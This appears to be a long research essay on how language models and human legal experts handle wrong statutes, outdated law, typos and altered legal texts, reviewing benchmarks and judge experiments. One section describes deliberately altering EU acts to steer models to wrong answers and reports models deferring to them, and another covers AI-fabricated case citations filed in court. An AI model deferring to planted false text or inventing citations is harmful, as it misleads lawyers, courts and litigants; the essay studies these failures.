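
This suggests that wording matters less when the text largely determines the answer, though predicting a missing clause is a different task from interpreting a disputed one. The errors also suggest that the models relied on familiar patterns. They were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Even then, they did better than any of the human groups. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms of the contract, the predictions changed too, so the models were also using the details of the particular deal. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the contract's specific language.

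## What a model does when it is given the wrong statute

The rest of a document often shows what the writer meant by a misspelt or badly chosen word. A wrong statute is harder to correct, because the model is supposed to judge the facts by it. In J&H, the worst loss from using a similar crime's provisions was about three times the worst loss from legal synonyms. A statute can be wrong in several ways, and a good reader would respond differently to each.

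### Four errors in a supplied statute

Zhao's fire falls under Article 134, on serious accidents at work. Someone who attaches the law to his case could make any of these mistakes:

| Error | What the model receives | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable provision | Article 114, on arson, quoted correctly | By checking the facts for intent |
| Outdated provision | Article 134 as it stood before its 2006 amendment | By checking the date or knowing of the amendment |
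| Wrong number | The current text of Article 134, headed "Article 114" | By knowing the numbering or looking it up |
| Altered wording | Article 134 with an invented sentence limiting it to fatal accidents | By comparing it with a genuine copy |

The correct charge is the same in every row. Even the outdated version of the statute applies to Zhao, because it covered employees of factories, mines and similar enterprises. It could give the wrong result for a defendant who worked elsewhere.

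A reader can reject the arson article by reasoning alone. Detecting the other errors usually requires outside knowledge, so a model misled by one of them may have reasoned correctly from a false premise.

Models also make such mistakes when they cite the law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 numbered citations in answers from 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist. GPT-5.4 was right 90.3% of the time and the weakest model 23.1%. If a lawyer pastes an answer that cites the wrong provision into a memo and gives the memo to another model, that model receives the wrong citation.

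### How statute retrieval picks the wrong provision

Many AI legal assistants search a collection of laws before they answer. The search system splits the laws into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and gives the model the passages with the closest embeddings, often five or ten.

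This procedure doesn't check whether the facts meet a provision's conditions. A report of a destructive fire resembles the arson article at least as much as the article on workplace accidents. The search also always returns a fixed number of passages, so when it misses the right article, it returns another in its place.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) shows how similarity misleads in a related task, matching passages of French court decisions to the articles they apply but do not cite. Of 66 false matches, 28 were in the right area of law but involved the wrong rule, such as a neighbouring article. In another 37, the passage used statutory language that the court had not applied, for example because a party had echoed an article in its claim.

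Provisions from different jurisdictions can also look almost identical. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) tested five models on US unemployment insurance, where many state provisions follow a federal model. Even with retrieved provisions, the best model answered only 68% of questions correctly. Some of its errors came from misreading provisions rather than failing to find them. For example, it gave Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, although the two provisions use nearly the same words.

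Textual similarity doesn't show whether a provision is in force. De Martim (2026) points out in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that a law loses its force through an event such as a repeal, which leaves its wording unchanged. Amending acts often state only the new words, so someone has to piece together the full text for any given date. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts cite law that has since been amended or repealed. A search of today's statutes would therefore often return the wrong version for an old dispute. An old collection of laws can also give the wrong version for a new dispute, but collections seem to go out of date more slowly. In a test that the same group had built on the Thai civil code of 2024, 2.3% of the citations were outdated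 two years later.

Web search does not solve the problem. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) asked models about events governed by earlier versions of German law. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events since late 2014 than for earlier ones. The researchers suspect that search engines favour recent pages, which carry the current text.

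Two further studies measured how well retrieval finds the right source. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each based on one passage of a handbook for judges. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched contracts and privacy policies.

| Study | Collection searched | Success in finding the right source |
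|---|---|---|
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Thai statutes, current text | 40% |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Thai statutes, text in force at the time | 48% |
| Butler and Butler | Victorian criminal law handbook | 52%, 53% or 86%, depending on the embedding |
| Reuter and colleagues | 362 non-disclosure agreements | Under 5% of retrieved passages came from the right agreement |

The last figure measures something different from the others. A search that returned the right passage along with 20 from other agreements would also score under 5%. The 86% comes from an embedding that Butler and Butler's own company sells.

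A model can answer correctly even when the search misses the right source. In Butler and Butler's test, a search using OpenAI's embedding found the intended passage for 52% of questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% correctly. Other passages may have covered the same point, or the answer may have been in the model's training data.

### Answers based on inapplicable or outdated law

Irrelevant provisions can harm a model's answers even when the right ones are present. *LegalGraphRAG* (2026) gave a model the correct documents for criminal cases and then added others that were legally plausible but did not fit the facts.

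| Documents supplied | Correct articles | Correct charge | Average error in prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | 74.7% | 42.8% | 24.3 months |
| Plus 2 irrelevant | 57.2% | 34.9% | 27.7 months |
| Plus 4 irrelevant | 51.1% | 32.9% | 28.4 months |
| Plus 6 irrelevant | 46.8% | 29.8% | 31.7 months |

With six irrelevant documents, the PDR is 37% for articles and 30% for charges. Well over half of the harm comes from the first two documents. Some of the harm could be due to the longer input, although J&H's results suggest that length matters less than content.

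Irrelevant material reduces some models' accuracy more than others'. In *Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension*, Shetty, Setty and Vidra (2026) had three models sort 60 short complaints in Tulu, a south Indian language, by legal topic. Adding passages from court papers cut Llama 3's accuracy from 60.0% to 23.3%, while the other two models showed no significant loss.

The best evidence on outdated law again comes from Akarajaradwong and colleagues. In one of their cases, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. A Thai court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that reads the current text will wrongly conclude that the sister should have won.

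The researchers gave 13 open models the correct section numbers for 1,670 such questions, along with either the text in force at the time or the current text. A panel of three other models graded the answers on the Thai bar exam's 0-to-10 scale.

| What has happened to the law since the decision | Questions | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amendment of the wording only | 331 | None |
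| Amendment of the rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

On average, the models were unaffected by amendments that merely rephrased a rule, such as one that replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a provision on dividing property. They were affected when the rule itself changed, and were wrong only because they had the wrong version. This is close to the pattern Chen and colleagues want. The result for repealed law is less informative about deference because a repealed section has no current text. The models were missing a provision rather than following a bad one.

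The losses are fairly small. With the right text, the models averaged about 3.5 points out of 10 across all the questions. The current text lowered their agreement with the court's verdict by 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 for repealed law, and hurt their reasoning more. Stronger models generally lost more, since a model that makes little use of the statute is less affected when the statute is wrong. The best of the 13, Muse Glimmer 30B, lost 1.35 points on repealed law, while the two weakest lost 0.27 and 0.48.

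### EU acts with altered wording

The errors in these tests were accidental, but in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, researchers at the University of Bologna deliberately changed legal texts to lead a model to a wrong answer. They took 880 pairs of EU acts in which one act affects the other, for example by repealing, correcting or extending it. They then had a Gemini model write 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions from these pairs. Three other language models, rather than lawyers, audited a sample of 100.

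One question about two fisheries regulations from 1983 is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December, after the newer regulation had come into force. The correct answer is that the newer regulation governed saithe, while a third regulation still governed herring.

Each model answered the questions without any legal text, then with the two genuine acts, and then with altered versions. The Gemini model wrote the altered versions after being given the correct answer and told to steer a reader towards a wrong one without stating it. It could change dates, exceptions or the relationship between the acts, or add distracting material. In the fisheries case, it put "UNIFORM" in the title, added a sentence applying the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moved the herring provisions to a less obvious place. These changes make the regulation seem to cover both fish.

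| Model | No text | Correct text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The numbers after the open models' names give their size in billions of parameters.

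Random guessing would score about 25%, and over 1,127 questions it would rarely differ from that by more than 2.5 points. If the altered text only made a model guess on some questions, the model would therefore score 25% or more. Six of the seven scored well below that, so the text must have led them to particular wrong options. If Gemini followed the altered text on some questions and answered the rest from memory with its usual 70.5% accuracy, it would have to have followed the text on about 80% of the questions to score 14.0%.

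GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7% when only a fifth of the passages were altered, compared with 53.9% with no text at all.

The kind of legal relationship also mattered. All seven models were hardest to mislead on questions about extending an act's application, where Gemini still got 44.2% right. It got only 4.7% right when a later act replaced an earlier one without saying so. One altered text in that category raised the level at which the Commission had to inform the Council from 2,800 to 2,900 million ECU (the EU's former unit of account), a change that the rest of the wording may not reveal.

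### The citation sycophancy index

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with whatever the user presents. The researchers measure it with a citation sycophancy index (CSI):

CSI = 1 − (accuracy with correct text − accuracy with altered text) ÷ (1 − accuracy with altered text)

For GPT-OSS 120B, this gives:

CSI = 1 − (0.925 − 0.134) ÷ (1 − 0.134) = 1 − 0.791 ÷ 0.866 = 0.087, or 8.7%

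A lower CSI means more deference, despite the name. Llama-3.1 8B has the highest CSI, at 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest, at 2.9%.

The formula simplifies to the error rate with correct text divided by the error rate with altered text. For GPT-OSS 120B, that is 7.5 ÷ 86.6, which again gives 8.7%. The measure is flawed because a model that makes fewer errors with correct text looks more sycophantic, even if it handles altered text equally well. Suppose two models both score 20% on altered text, but one scores 80% on correct text and the other 96%. Their CSIs are 25% and 5%, so the second looks far more sycophantic. Gemini's CSI is a third of GPT-OSS 120B's for this reason, although Gemini did slightly better on altered text.

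Two companion indices compare errors in the same way. The grounding inefficiency index divides errors with correct text by errors with no text, and is 20% for GPT-OSS 120B. The parametric override index divides errors with no text by errors with altered text, and is meant to measure how well a model keeps to what it learned in training. It is 53% for GPT-OSS 20B and 43% for the 120B version, mainly because the larger model made fewer errors with no text. The two did almost equally badly on altered text, so the lower index is weak evidence that the larger model is more easily misled.

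### Whether larger models defer more

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* concludes that larger models defer more, but the raw scores on altered text offer limited support for this. The two GPT-OSS models and Gemini, whose size Google has not published, score lowest. Among the smaller models, accuracy rises from 17.7% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen to 20.3% and 31.8% for the two 8-billion-parameter models, then falls to 19.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Mistral.

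Comparing models from the same family is fairer, since their training is more alike. The larger Qwen was less affected by altered text than the smaller one. The larger GPT-OSS did worse than the smaller one by 0.3 points, or about three questions, despite having six times as many parameters.

The researchers suggest that models trained to reason at length are better at finding justifications for a false text. But they ran the reasoning models at low effort, so the results show little about the effect of longer reasoning. A simpler explanation is that models better at using a text follow it more closely, even when it is wrong. Altered text misled Llama least, but Llama was also the worst at using correct text. Similarly, the weakest models in the Thai test were hurt least by the wrong version.

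Llama's apparent resistance may not extend to other errors. Shetty and colleagues tested three models and found that irrelevant court papers significantly harmed the performance of only one, the related Llama 3.

The claim that law is especially vulnerable is also based on few models. In the researchers' parallel test with medical exam questions, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B kept 51.5% and 54.8% accuracy on altered text, far above their legal scores. Gemini's medical score was only 18.8%, and the other four models did worse in medicine than in law.

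### Is it a mistake to follow the supplied law?

A lawyer who remembers one rule and reads another in the statute book will usually trust the book, because laws change. The case for trusting the supplied text is stronger for a model, because its training data ends at a fixed date. On this view, a model that follows an altered regulation is doing what its users want, and whoever supplied the text is to blame.

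There is good evidence that memory is a poor alternative. Prior and colleagues asked 115 questions about German provisions that had changed after the tested models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of his lease. An email has been enough since January 2025, but a model relying on the old rule, which required a signed letter, would tell him that his objection was invalid. From memory, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome on 24% of the questions and GPT-5.1 on 40%. With provisions retrieved for the right date, they reached up to 87% and 83%.

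A model's memory can also favour new law when an older law applies. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on Chinese civil cases from around 2021, when the Civil Code took effect. Without any statute in the input, all nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when an earlier law did. Yet when shown a provision, they could tell which version it came from at least 88% of the time. If such a model relied on memory instead of the statute it was given, it would often replace a correct old provision with a new one that doesn't apply.

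The scores in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* can be used to estimate roughly how often a supplied text must be genuine for a model to do better by relying on it. Let p be the share of supplied texts that are genuine. A model that always uses the text as Gemini did is right in 97.5p + 14.0(1 − p) per cent of cases, while one that ignores it is right in 70.5%. Using the text is therefore better if p is above about 68%. For the other six models, the threshold lies between 41% and 62%. It tends to be higher for models that know more, because a false text can spoil more answers they would otherwise get right. In practice the thresholds should be lower, since few wrong provisions are as misleading as these.

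The researchers reply that the models did not have to follow the text. Their instructions were to use the acts where relevant and reliable and to "remain alert to details that may be incomplete or misleading". Many of the models also had better information. Assuming that Gemini guessed at random whenever it could not answer a question, it could answer about 61% of the questions without the text and without guessing. With the text, it must then have abandoned a correct answer on at least 47% of the questions.

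This rules out the idea that the models were only following instructions. It is less clear that they had good grounds to reject the text. The prompt included the same warning with genuine acts, so the warning could not help a model identify the false ones. The prompt also included an instruction to analyse how one act affected the other, which encouraged the models to accept both as written. In the fisheries case, a careful reader might wonder why a regulation with a "uniform" title still contained separate rules for herring. Only a reader who remembered the original figure could object to the changed threshold of 2,900 million ECU.

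A good lawyer who noticed a conflict would report it and check the source. The models in this test could do neither, because they could answer only with a letter. But allowing models to object may not be enough. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on fire-safety regulations, found that models with only part of the necessary law often gave unsupported answers instead of declining.

Deference to the supplied text seems to be a sensible default that these models applied too widely. The strongest evidence comes from the test in which four-fifths of the passages were genuine. GPT-OSS 20B had some chance to notice contradictions in that test, but it still did worse than it would have done by ignoring the documents.

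### The missing test of wrong section numbers

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* covers only altered wording. The researchers gave the models the two acts that the question was about, so they did not test inapplicable provisions. Some alterations changed a date, but an invented date is different from a genuine earlier version of a law. The researchers also did not test correct text labelled with the wrong number.

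No published study appears to have tested the effect of a wrong statute citation by itself. The closest, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), covers citations of court cases and leaves statutes for future work. Verma took passages from real court opinions and briefs and either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. The models were then given the text of the cited source and had to decide whether it supported the claim. The table shows four of the 14 configurations on court opinions.

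| Model | Caught: unrelated case | Caught: wrong page of the right case | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Models that failed to spot a wrong page tended to accept it because it discussed the same topic. Some of these misses may be defensible, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and, for court opinions, agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time.

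In Verma's test, the wrong number comes with the wrong text, as when a clerk types 114 for 134 and a program looks up Article 114. If someone instead prints the right text under the wrong number, the text still supports the charge and only the number is false. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It changes the page, volume or series in a case citation and asks models to find and correct the error in a short paragraph of analysis. But it covers cases rather than statutes, and it does not test whether the false number changes a legal conclusion.

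A direct test would be simple to build. Researchers could give a model Zhao's case with the text of Article 134 headed "Article 114", rerun the clean version as a control, and score the charge and the cited article separately. A model that relied on the text would keep the accident charge but might copy the wrong number. If it associated the number with arson, it might change the charge as well. An answer with the right charge and the wrong article would pass J&H, which tests only for the crime, but would fail Chen and colleagues' statute selection task, in which the article numbers are the answer.

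## What lawyers and judges overlook

Hu and colleagues assume that legal experts overlook small mistakes in a document and base their decisions on logic. But overlooking a mistake can be harmless or serious. A judge who reads "neglignetly" as "negligently" loses nothing. A judge who fails to notice that a report puts Zhao's loss at 300,000 yuan on one page and three million on another has missed an error that could decide the case. The argument against models depends on experts ignoring harmless slips, noticing errors that matter, and then deciding on the law alone. There is good evidence that experts ignore harmless slips, but much weaker evidence that they do the other two.

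### Reading past a misspelling

People can read jumbled words, but it takes them longer. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eyes of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. About 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Letters swapped | "Problem" becomes | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 |
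| At the end | problme | 189 |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half of them said they had not understood a few words. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults and 20 people over 65. Both groups read the jumbled text more slowly but understood it normally. The researchers had warned them to expect jumbled letters, which helps, but people reading a court file get no such warning.

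People find words with wrong letters harder to read than words with swapped letters. In a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues summarise, replacing letters made reading take two to four times as long, and comprehension suffered unless the new letter was inside the word and looked like the old one. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 likewise lost more accuracy with wrong letters than with swapped ones, though not every model did.

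Misspellings mostly slow people down. Readers look longer at the word, go back, and usually work out what it should be. A model that is allowed to answer only with an option number can't spend longer on a hard word, and extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.4.

Chinese readers also cope well with a wrong character. In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed 32 students sentences with one faulty character. The students took 2.58 seconds on average to read a correct sentence, 2.91 seconds if the wrong character looked like the right one, and 3.02 seconds if it only sounded like it, as typical pinyin typing errors do. Across the whole experiment, they answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly. But the wrong character never formed a real word with the one after it, so readers could notice the error.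 We can't tell from this experiment how they would handle a mix-up between the two ways of writing *dingjin*, which are both real words, one meaning a forfeitable deposit and the other an advance payment.

None of these experiments tested lawyers or used legal documents. One of the English sentences was about a boy who could not solve a problem and asked for help. But lawyers read for a living, so it would be surprising if they did much worse than the participants with a misspelt "negligently".

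### Errors that readers miss

Readers often don't notice jumbled letters, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge. This helps them read past typos like "probelm", but it also leads them to miss more serious errors.

In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) asked 48 adults to correct passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors. They fixed 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammatical errors and only 39% of the errors of meaning, such as a passage saying that snow was "never" building up on a mountain when it should have said "always". When Shafto marked where the errors were, overall accuracy rose from 59% to 83%, so more than half of the failures came from not noticing an error rather than not knowing how to fix it. Older adults did as well as young ones on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning.

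Someone who misses that "never" has probably understood the passage, because the rest of it describes snow piling up. But a contract reader who supplies the expected word may be wrong about what the parties signed. A lawyer who expects "the tenant is not liable" could miss that the contract says "the tenant is now liable". Models have a similar weakness, since plausible wrong words hurt their performance on the LEXam questions more than inserted letters did.

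Lawyers also can't simply proofread everything they read. In *One page of text*, an eye-tracking study, people checking spelling took longer and understood less than people reading normally.

Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, cite a comparison of contract review in which lawyers were 85% accurate and software from the company LawGeex was 94% accurate. LawGeex had an interest in the result, and the comparison dates from 2018 or earlier, before today's language models. The lawyers' score can't be used to rank them against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 53% of the flaws that Roy Choudhury and colleagues planted in contracts, because the contracts, the flaws and the scoring all differed. It does show that trained reviewers who are looking for problems still get some wrong.

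### How the law treats a slip

Legal systems have rules for handling errors. In US federal courts, an indictment must cite the statute behind each charge. Under Rule 7(c)(2), reproduced in Justia's *Fed. R. Crim. P. 7*, a wrong or missing citation is not grounds to dismiss the indictment or reverse a conviction unless it misled the defendant and so caused prejudice.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case of a man named Williams, whose indictment cited the wrong section of the criminal code. It cited section 471, on making counterfeit money, but its caption and text described possessing counterfeit money, which is section 472. The court rejected his objection because he had not even tried to show that the citation misled him. The Ninth Circuit (2014) also rejected such an objection from a man convicted of falsely identifying wildlife. According to the Department of Justice's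 *Citation of the Statute Violated*, American law did not regard the citation as part of the indictment when the federal rules came into force.

Williams's indictment is a real counterpart to Zhao's case, in which the text of Article 134 appeared under the heading "Article 114". The court in Williams's case relied on the description of the conduct and treated the statute number as a label.

American courts also correct obvious drafting mistakes in statutes and contracts, under the scrivener's error doctrine. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the quotation marks in a 1916 statute were in the wrong place. It read the statute as if they were placed correctly, so a provision allowing small-town banks to sell insurance was still in force. The doctrine applies only when the rest of the text makes the mistake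 plain. It would cover "neglignetly", but not "carelessly" in place of "negligently", because the drafter might have meant it.

Chinese civil procedure makes a similar distinction. A court can issue a ruling to correct slips of the pen in its own judgment, such as miswritten words and miscalculated sums. If the court applied the wrong law, such a ruling is not enough, and the losing party has to appeal or seek a retrial. A judgment that names the right offence but mistypes the article therefore has a different kind of fault from one that convicts Zhao of arson, even if "114" appears in both.

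These rules support part of what Hu and colleagues assume, because they show that courts overlook minor errors when the meaning is clear. But the rules exist because judges and prosecutors make such errors, and a court can apply them only after somebody has noticed the error.

### False citations that lawyers signed

Courts are much less forgiving when a cited case doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions about AI-fabricated material in court. Its total has grown quickly:

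| Date | Decisions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
| April 2026 | Over 1,200 | KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill (2026) |

Of the 2,184 decisions, 1,492 came from the United States. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The penalties have grown too. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs.

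Judges have occasionally repeated such citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. American judges often sign orders that one side has drafted, so a false citation can end up in an order without either the lawyer or the judge looking it up.

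The database doesn't show how often lawyers miss a false citation, because it contains only the ones somebody caught. Nobody knows how many went unnoticed or how many filings had no false citations. Part of the growth must come from more people using AI and more opponents checking for it. Most of these lawyers were probably not misled by anything they read in a source, since the cited source did not exist. Leading models in Verma's test caught nearly all citations of unrelated cases, but they were given the text of the cited source. A lawyer who read the same text would presumably do well too.

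A real case that doesn't support the point is harder to catch than a fabricated one, because a lookup confirms that it exists. Charlotin records misrepresented material separately from fabricated material. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that covers both, since filings must now verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

In Williams's indictment, the wrong number appeared beside an accurate description of the offence, and nobody relied on the number. A brief, by contrast, cites a case so that the judge will rely on it. A wrong citation does more harm when more of the argument depends on it, and the same should be true when the reader is a model.

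### Whether judges decide on the law alone

Hu and colleagues' premise has another half, that experts judge by logic. Experiments on judges give it mixed support at best.

In a 2006 experiment, Englich and colleagues found that experienced legal professionals shifted their sentences towards a number unrelated to the case, even when it came from a throw of dice. Psychologists call this anchoring.

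Other experiments change how likeable a party is. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 31 US federal judges decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied which way a precedent pointed and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

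With only 31 judges, about 15 in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two rates is about 35 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The precedent was also weak, so a judge who declined to follow it was not necessarily wrong, but the effect of the defendant's character on the judges' decisions is harder to excuse.

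A larger experiment did not find that effect. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. Sympathy made no detectable difference to their decisions, and the evidence that the law made a difference was weak.

In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz tested 339 legal practitioners and 300 laypeople on ambiguous rules. One question was whether leaving water containers in the open counts as littering. In one version the water was for hikers, and in the other it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy affected the laypeople in all four cases and the practitioners in two. Telling participants to keep to the plain meaning of the text reduced the effect.

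Katz also reviews earlier studies of judges, including an experiment in which they had to decide whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport counts as forging an identification document. Some judges read that the defendant wanted to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and others that he was tracking down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. The motive influenced their answers, although it has no bearing on what counts as forgery. Another study found that judges and lawyers, unlike laypeople and law students, did not favour people who shared their politics. Legal training seems to protect against some irrelevant influences but not others.

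The experiments changed a number or a personal detail, not the spelling, so they don't show that a typing error or a synonym would sway a judge. They are more relevant to the attack that did the most damage in J&H, a stated opinion that Zhao committed arson. Katz cites research in which judges found it hard to ignore irrelevant information even when told to. A court may therefore be expecting too much if it relies on its judges to ignore a colleague's firm but mistaken opinion, though measuring the effect would require a direct test.

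### The same cases given to models

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes case to GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, while the judges had done the opposite. In Chen and colleagues' terms, GPT-4o changed its answer only in response to the change that had legal weight. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and found that the students also followed the law, while the judges followed sympathy.

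GPT-4o's position was hard to change. Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. However, the experiment had been in print for years, so it may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

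The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner reported a similar result. Asked which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and made some factual and legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges. He thinks experienced judges depart from rules for good reasons, and that models have learned only the official explanations judges give in their opinions. Those explanations can differ from how the judges decided, as with Spamann and Klöhn's judges, who never mentioned the defendant's character.

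*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, with about 50,000 decisions on six short cases in which a rule conflicted with fairness. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were far more rigid than laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and their answers varied less. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on justice.

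That last result makes "rule-bound" a slightly misleading description, because the models closely followed whatever standard the instructions set, which was usually the law. This fits the results with altered EU acts, where models followed the supplied text too closely. A model may apply a false statute and give little weight to a defendant's sick child for the same reason, since the prompt presents the statute as the rule to apply and the child as background.

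Other experiments found less strict models. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) put an irrelevant dice total in front of a shoplifting case and asked a model called Jev for a decision. Changing the total moved the average sentence in the same direction as it had for the legal professionals in 2006. This happened even though Jev had answered nine trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, correctly in all 500 attempts.

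In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors. An emotional statement by the defendant made a modest majority of the models more lenient but made some harsher, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse made a sizable minority more lenient, including DeepSeek-V4, and made no difference to half. Many courts consider remorse in sentencing, so leniency towards it can be appropriate there, but it would be a mistake if the only question were whether the defendant was guilty.

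*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models' results with published results for people. Each version of a case changed one detail.

| Detail changed | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| A student becomes the victim of minor harm | Her moral character rated 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| The company accused of discrimination is prestigious | Pays 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times as much |
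| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The models were swayed more than people by victim status, and mostly less by prestige. Liu's human figures come from other studies with somewhat different cases, and none of the comparisons is specifically with judges. Each model result averages only ten runs, which varied a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash's damages awards, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Some of the differences could therefore be due to variation between runs.

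One of Liu's more encouraging findings is also weaker than it looks. People rated the victim of a sexual assault as less moral if she had first consented to intimacy and then withdrawn her consent, and no model did. But only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings for both versions, and both gave the maximum of 9 each time, so their ratings could not have shown a small penalty.

In these experiments, models followed explicit rules more strictly than judges did when the distraction was a sympathetic person. Irrelevant details still often affected the models' answers when they had to choose a number, such as a sentence or an award, with little guidance from the law. Judges are also swayed by irrelevant details when choosing such numbers, which may be why anchoring experiments use sentencing. Prestige, however, mostly affected models less than it affected people.

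### Testing people and models on the same errors

Spamann and Klöhn tested judges on altered versions of a war crimes case, and Posner and Saran later tested GPT-4o on the same altered case. The versions differed in the precedent and the defendant, not in the spelling or the statute. Comparisons between people and models are less direct for the errors in Zhao's case. J&H's main paper reports no test of lawyers, and the experiments with misspelled LEXam questions or rewritten EU acts compared only models.

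Verma's citation test comes closer, because legal analysts also judged a small sample of the citations. But they were checking the labels, so when they disagreed with an intended answer, either they or the test could have been wrong. Arbel and Hoffman gave people and models the same contracts with a term hidden, but they reported the effect of rewriting other terms only for the models.

A proper comparison of lawyers and models would not be hard to set up. Both would receive the same clean and altered cases, but each lawyer would see only one version of a case, so that the change did not stand out. A second group of lawyers would also read the clean text, to measure how often lawyers disagree about a case with no errors in it. That disagreement is the human counterpart of a model giving different answers to the same text on different runs.

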